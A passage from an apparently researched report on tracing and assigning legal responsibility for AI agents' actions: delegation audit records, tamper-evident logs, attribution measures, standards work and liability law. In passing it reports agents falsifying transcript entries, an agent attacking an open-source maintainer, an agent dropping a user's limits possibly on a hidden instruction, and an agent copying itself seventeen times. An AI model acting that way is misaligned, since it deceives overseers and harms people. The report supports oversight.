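  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "scope": ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": {
    "expires_at": "2026-05-14T10:30:00Z"
  }
}
```

An auditor starts with the booking and follows the parent identifiers back to Ana:

1. The booking, act-004, breaks the limits that Ana's agent set. Its parent is del-003.
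2. In del-003, the airline's agent received no limit on cabin or price, so it stayed within its instructions. The parent is del-002.
3. In del-002, the agency's agent did receive both limits.
4. In int-001, Ana asked for a cheap flight, and an economy seat for €200 is a fair reading of that.

The limits were in del-002 but not in del-003, so the agency's agent dropped them. If they had been missing from del-002 as well, the mistake would have been Ana's agent's. If del-003 had included them, the airline's agent would have been at fault for ignoring them.

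The auditor should also look for a record of an authorisation transition. If Ana had approved a more expensive ticket at 10:00:03, this record would show her limit rising from €200 to, say, €900, and nobody would have exceeded their authority. Its absence suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody asked her. Nian and colleagues point out that a step that never happened looks the same as one that nobody recorded, unless the software also marks where each phase of its work begins and ends.

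### Records that an outsider can trust

An agent, or the company behind it, can write anything in its own record, and some of OpenAI's agents did falsify entries in their transcripts in July. Kühlewind and Birkholz design their draft for an agent that nobody trusts. They write that an agent's own records may be useful to its operator but can't settle a dispute with a third party. The draft offers three protections, and an auditor can ask for whichever ones the case requires.

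Attestation ties a record to its source. In the simplest form, the agency's agent signs del-003 with its own key, and the airline keeps the signed copy. The agency then can't plausibly claim that its agent passed on the price limit. In a stronger form, remote attestation, the computer supplies evidence of the software and configuration it was running when it made the record, and a separate verifier checks that evidence.

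An independent audit store keeps records away from the agents they describe. If another organisation holds the entry, the agency's agent can't edit it.

A transparency log, like the one Sigstore uses for software, issues a receipt for each record. If the agency adds a price limit to its copy of del-003 after Ana complains, the altered copy no longer matches the receipt. Nian and colleagues note that a signature protects a record only from the moment of signing, so signing old logs in response to a complaint does not show what they contained before.

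These protections preserve a record but don't ensure that it is accurate. The agency's agent could write a delegation record that includes the €200 limit, sign it, register it, and then send the airline a message that omits the limit. Only the airline's record of the message it received would expose this. Records of the same event from two companies with opposing interests are therefore better evidence than one record with strong cryptographic protection.

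That is also where the flight example is weakest. The airline runs both the last agent in the chain and the booking system that records the result. If its agent had received the limits and ignored them, all the evidence after the agency's request would come from the airline, which would have a motive to hide what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what it did, or with operators who all collude. They also allow a less demanding arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the operators, but the agency and the airline would each hold the other's records.

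### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a set of records identifies the parties behind an agent's actions. Both start from the true chain of parties for each action, from the one that carried it out (the executor) back to the person who started the task. For each action *i* of the *n* that matter, *d*ᵢ is the number of parties in the true chain, and *r*ᵢ is the number an auditor can recover, counting back from the executor and stopping at the first gap.

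- Attribution completeness is the share of actions with a fully recovered chain: (number of actions for which *r*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ) / *n*.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered: (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose that Ana's trip involved five actions and that the companies kept only partial records:

| Action | True chain | Parties in the chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
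| Compare fares | Ana's agent, Ana | 2 | 2 |
| Check which seats are free | Agency's agent, Ana's agent, Ana | 3 | 3 |
| Book the seat | Airline's agent, agency's agent, Ana's agent, Ana | 4 | 1 |
| Charge the card | Agency's agent, Ana's agent, Ana | 3 | 2 |
| Add the flight to Ana's calendar | Ana's agent, Ana | 2 | 2 |

The auditor recovers the whole chain for three of the five actions, so completeness is 60%. The depth is (2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2.0, compared with 2.8 if nothing were missing.

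A depth of 2.0 means little without the completeness figure. A simpler system that had only two-party chains and recovered them all would also have a depth of 2.0, but its completeness would be 100%. Nian and colleagues use completeness to decide whether a system is auditable, and treat depth as a diagnostic. Completeness can mislead too, because it gives every action the same weight. Here the two broken chains belong to the booking and the payment, the only actions Ana would complain about.

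The measures are also strict because they stop at the first gap. The airline knows Ana's name from the ticket, but the booking still scores 1 because the agents between Ana and the airline's agent are missing. The low score is fair for an engineer looking for the faulty agent, who needs those middle links, but a fraud investigator might need only the airline's agent and Ana.

Both measures require knowing the true chains, which the logs of a real incident alone can't establish. They are therefore most useful for testing a logging system on staged tasks before it goes into service.

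A full chain may also not be enough to check whether an agent followed the rules. Nian and colleagues show that if the records omit a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide whether the agent followed that rule, however many events the records contain. The draft's sample action record has this problem because it shows that an agent created a calendar event but has no field for the event's details. A flight record on the same pattern wouldn't show the cabin, so an auditor could find out who booked Ana's seat but not whether it was in economy.

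Better records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program built by members of their team that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model often takes seconds to respond. But it recorded only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain behind them.

### What organisations can trace today

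In a survey described in Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of respondents said their organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" in all their computing environments. Another 46% said they could in some environments, 9% said they could not in any, and 16% weren't sure.

Under that wording, a company that can trace a deletion to a server but not to an employee could count itself among the 28%, so the share that can always name a responsible person is probably lower. Only 21% kept an up-to-date register of their agents, and without one it is hard to know what there is to trace.

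Strata Identity, a company that sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing. Strata benefits if companies feel unprepared. The 285 online responses, collected from IT and security staff in September and October 2025, are the respondents' own estimates, which nobody tested. They are also more than a year old, and many companies have since deployed more agents. The 28% figure suggests that full traceability was uncommon in late 2025, but it is not a precise measurement.

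One likely reason is that several agents can share the same credentials. In the same survey, 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed API keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords, both of which can be shared. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a later survey, commissioned by another identity company, Aembit, in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell their agents' activity from that of people.

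### Where the standard stands

There is no agreed standard yet for audit records of agent actions. In May 2026, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kühlewind, 2026), a message to an IETF mailing list, presented a draft charter for a new working group. The group would define a common data model, extend existing protocols to carry the audit context, and write deployment advice. Later that month, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) formally requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, an open discussion the IETF holds to decide whether a topic deserves new work.

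The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Thomas Fossati, an engineer, had commented on the mailing list that the plan overlapped considerably with existing groups, and the request itself listed six areas of overlap, including OAuth and Web Bot Auth. This overlap may have counted against the request, but its public history gives no reason for the decision.

The session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside the most time, half an hour, for an open discussion of what a group should cover. Speakers presented three uses for audit records: helping ordinary users, tracking changes to a company's cloud systems, and auditing conversations in text and audio.

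Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is still their own proposal and expires in March 2027 unless they renew it. Ten of the specifications it lists as essential were still drafts in September. Even if the IETF forms a group soon, companies that need audit records in 2027 will probably have to choose their own formats.

### What the records reveal about users

A record good enough to settle Ana's dispute contains a lot of personal information about her. Her request might include why she is going to Lisbon, and her agent's reasoning might include her bank balance.

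The shared trace identifier adds to the risk of tracking that Flanagan describes, because any two companies that hold it can match their records. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the context can reveal who took part earlier in a task and roughly how large the task is, even to a company that never sees the request. They suggest several remedies:

- The transparency log can hold only a hash of a conversation, while the text stays somewhere more private.
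- Software can encrypt the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it.
- Each service can receive a different identifier for the same user, where nobody needs to match the records.
- A company can replace the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless code before passing a request on, and keep the key to the code itself.

A plain hash is poor protection for a short message such as "Yes, book it", because anyone can hash likely messages and look for a match. The software should therefore add a secret random value before hashing. If the booking agency identifies Ana and her agent only by a code, the airline learns less about her, but an auditor then needs the agency's help to connect the booking to her request, and in this example the agency is the party at fault.

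Nian and colleagues concede that detailed audit records can conflict with laws such as the EU's GDPR, which bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need. They don't say how much data a company can remove before the records stop being useful. A sensible compromise would be to keep full records of payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and much less detailed records of searches.

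### Order, cause and fault

A complete and accurate set of records, like a chain of tokens, shows mainly the order of events. The auditor knows that the agency's agent dropped the price limit, but not whether the model overlooked it, the airline's system had no field for a maximum price, or the agent followed a hidden instruction to ignore it. Only the agency could rerun the agent from that step to find out.

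Blame is even harder to assign. The airline's agent followed its instructions, but it sold a stranger an expensive ticket with no right to cancel and didn't ask whether she wanted that. Some people would hold the airline partly responsible, and the records aren't enough to decide whether it is.

The parent identifier can also make a task look simpler than it was. In the draft's sample records, it holds a single event, which the software chooses. Suppose another agent had wrongly told the agency's agent that economy was full. That message would have helped cause the booking, but it wouldn't appear in the delegation chain because it passed on no authority. An auditor who followed only the parent identifiers from Ana's ticket would blame the agency's agent and never find the one that had misled it. Nian and colleagues accept that when several agents contribute to an outcome, an auditor has to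 recover a network of influences instead of a chain.

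## Legal responsibility once the agent is known, 2024 to 2026

Even when nobody disputes which agent did something, a court has to decide who is legally responsible for it. An agent owns nothing, and the law does not yet let a victim sue it. The victim has to sue a person or company behind the agent, and what the victim must prove depends on whom they sue.

### One accusation and four possible defendants

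Suppose the residents' association is in California and its secretary has an agent write and publish a monthly newsletter. In June the agent writes that Dev, a resident, took $4,000 from the repair fund. In fact the association had repaid him for a plumber's bill, and the agent misread the entry in the accounts. The transcript shows which instance wrote the sentence, so the attribution is certain.

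Dev's claim would be for defamation. Under US law, he normally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him to others and was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

| Defendant | What Dev would have to show | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
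| Operator: the secretary and the association | They took too little care, for example by letting the agent publish unchecked claims about people | The agent's instructions, the approval log, the date of Dev's first complaint |
| Model provider | It knew that this customer's agent was publishing such claims and did nothing | Abuse reports, the customer's account history |
| Developer | It knew or should have known that the model invented accusations, and added too few safeguards or warnings | Test results, earlier incident reports, the model version |
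| Platform: the website that hosts the newsletter | It helped to create the accusation and did not merely host it | The site's records of who supplied the text |

The operator is the easiest of the four to sue. If the secretary told the agent to name anyone who had taken money from the fund, that instruction is evidence against her. The claim against the model provider is the least tested.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields a US website from liability for content that someone else supplied. That protection is much less certain if the site's own agent wrote the post. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, so the time of Dev's complaint would matter there as well.

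Developers have had some success in court. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had summarised a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. The judge found no proof of negligence, and noted that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the summary. Dev's case would be stronger in one respect, because his neighbours read the accusation in a newsletter that carried no such warning.

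### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The secretary therefore can't defend herself by showing that the agent chose the words.

The statute doesn't make her liable, though. She can still argue that she took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the accusation, or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute also doesn't divide responsibility between her and the developer.

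The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer denied commissioning the attack. In a Californian court, the operator could not use the agent's independence as a defence, but the agent's standing instructions would still be important evidence of whether the operator should have expected something like the attack, as would the fact that the operator left the agent running for six days afterwards.

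### European duties to keep and disclose records

This evidence can be used only if someone has kept it. The EU AI Act is the main law that requires logs, but only for "high-risk" systems. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Other articles require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

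These duties have not started. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July 2026, set new dates:

| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those for toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

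A private company's system is exempt if it is already on the market on the date the rules take effect for its type of system, unless someone significantly changes its design. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet the logging rule.

The association's newsletter agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, and neither would most agents that shop, write code or edit wikis. Article 12 covers high-risk systems, but it does not expressly require a record of who delegated what to whom. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy the article where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. That is a sensible reading of the article's purpose,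 but a company could reply that the wording requires less.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, order companies under its direct supervision to keep data the office needs to check compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting transcripts after an incident, but it can't recover logs the company never made.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, helps victims who know that a company has records but can't see them. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not negligent. The rules on evidence work as follows:

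1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, once the claimant shows that this is likely.

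The presumption in step 3 gives a developer a strong reason to hand over a damaging transcript. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A person whose agent deleted the family photographs could claim under it, but Dev could not claim for his reputation, nor Ana for the price of her business-class ticket.

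### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the best-known court case about an agent's actions, the agent did not identify itself. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose Assistant can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

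Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. As the JOLT Digest explains, the judge distinguished between a user's consent and the site's, and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon revoked permission. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

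The appeal turned on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the route that the judges examined:

1. The user asks the Assistant to buy something.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
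4. The user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's site with the Assistant's help. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Legal attribution therefore depends on where the agent runs, a technical detail that most users would never notice. If the same agent ran on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, Perplexity itself might have "accessed" the site. Cooley points out that the result could also change if the company had more control over its agent. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do for their users. He says the company becomes the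 legally relevant actor at some point, but calls the line "undefined and currently invisible".

The judges found that Amazon's claim was likely to fail because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether the Assistant should have identified itself. They left contract and tort claims open, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. For now, a duty to identify an agent to a US shop is likely to come from the shop's terms, and it is the customer who has agreed to them.

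The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the decision partly because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed users to criminal liability. But if the user accessed the site, the user may also have broken the contract. Goldman worries that people would need to check each site's rules before sending an agent there, although he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has stated their wishes so clearly.

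On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Network traffic records could matter a great deal because the August ruling relied on the route the traffic took. That ruling was also preliminary and based on limited evidence, so a full trial could end differently.

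Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, a Meta assistant. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but the company could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits, because users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law.

### Making a named person or company responsible

Courts are applying existing rules to new cases, and scholars disagree about what should replace or supplement those rules. Many scholars propose deciding in advance which human or company is legally responsible for each agent. Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who says the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause injuries.

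Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme from an August workshop that would put this into practice. The operator registers the agent with a third party, which records the legal person responsible and issues a pseudonymous identifier. As with a car's number plate, most people can't tell from the identifier who is responsible, but an injured party can ask the registry to trace it. A neutral holder could keep sensitive details until a legal process required their release. Dev would know whom to approach, and the operator would have a reason to supervise the agent.

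The danger is that the person registered as responsible had no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Records indicated that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Investigators found that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but she had not designed the software or decided to disable the emergency braking.

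An approval log can do the same to an office worker. Suppose a company has Chloe approve 400 agent-written posts in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each and can't see the accounts they are based on. If one post contains a false accusation, the log will accurately show that she approved it. Article 12 requires logs from remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified the results. This could be unfair to those people unless the logs also show what they could see and how long they had.

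Registering the company instead of the employee would avoid much of this. Employers are already generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a victim would lose little. The company should still record who set the workload and who could have stopped the agent, because otherwise it may discipline Chloe for a decision her manager made.

### Making the developer liable

Developers can correct a model for all its users at once, and they can usually pay damages. Arbel and colleagues cite Gabriel Weil's proposal to use tort law to shift more of the risk onto developers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps in liability especially serious for model developers.

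Congress has a discussion draft of this kind, the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the publication Transformer, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under the draft as described, the operator's instructions would remain important evidence, since a developer could argue that the secretary had intended the accusation.

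The usual argument against holding developers liable is that they don't choose an agent's task, tools or instructions, and often can't see them. If developers have to pay for every operator's carelessness, they will raise prices for careful customers or restrict what their models can do. A claimant who could sue a developer would also have to identify the right one. The matplotlib agent switched between models from several companies, so its victim would need to know which model wrote the post.

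Liability for defects, as in the EU directive, is easier to defend than liability for everything a model does. It makes the developer pay when the model is unsafe in ordinary use and leaves the operator responsible for reckless instructions. In many cases both will have contributed to the harm, and a court will need the developer's test results and the operator's transcript to divide the damages.

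### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans liable will not be enough, because agents already make many decisions that no person reviews and owners can't prevent every harm. They want the law to give agents incentives directly, for example by confiscating money or withdrawing permissions. They argue that this doesn't require an agent to be conscious.

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent and a human "thin" identity, and the boundary between one agent and another "thick" identity. In their story about the home network, a court that only wants to find the user doesn't need to know whether the Claude agent and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. The number matters a lot if the court wants to penalise the agent, because shutting down one copy achieves little if the other seventeen pursue the same goal, and penalising all eighteen is pointless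 if only one went wrong.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. A digital certificate would prove that an action was the A-corp's, and the agent managing it could grant narrower permissions to others. A court could then count A-corps instead of copies of an AI agent.

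Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to develop consistent goals. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the agents in charge would share control only with others that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. This prediction is plausible over a long period, but the market it describes doesn't exist, and an A-corp could do considerable harm before going bankrupt.

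Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create such entities, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. They are not convinced that agents need legal personhood, since existing tort, property and company law may be enough. They also warn that people could use personhood to escape liability. If the secretary ran the newsletter through an A-corp that held $500, Dev might collect only $500 of a $50,000 award. Compulsory insurance would help. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold responsible any owner who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but Dev would then need evidence of how much control the secretary had.

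The certificate is more useful for identifying the A-corp behind a business transaction than the one behind a wrongful act. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a certificate, so an agent that wants to spend an A-corp's money has to show whose money it is. Nobody needs a certificate to post a false accusation on a website, so Dev would still have to prove which A-corp, if any, was behind it.
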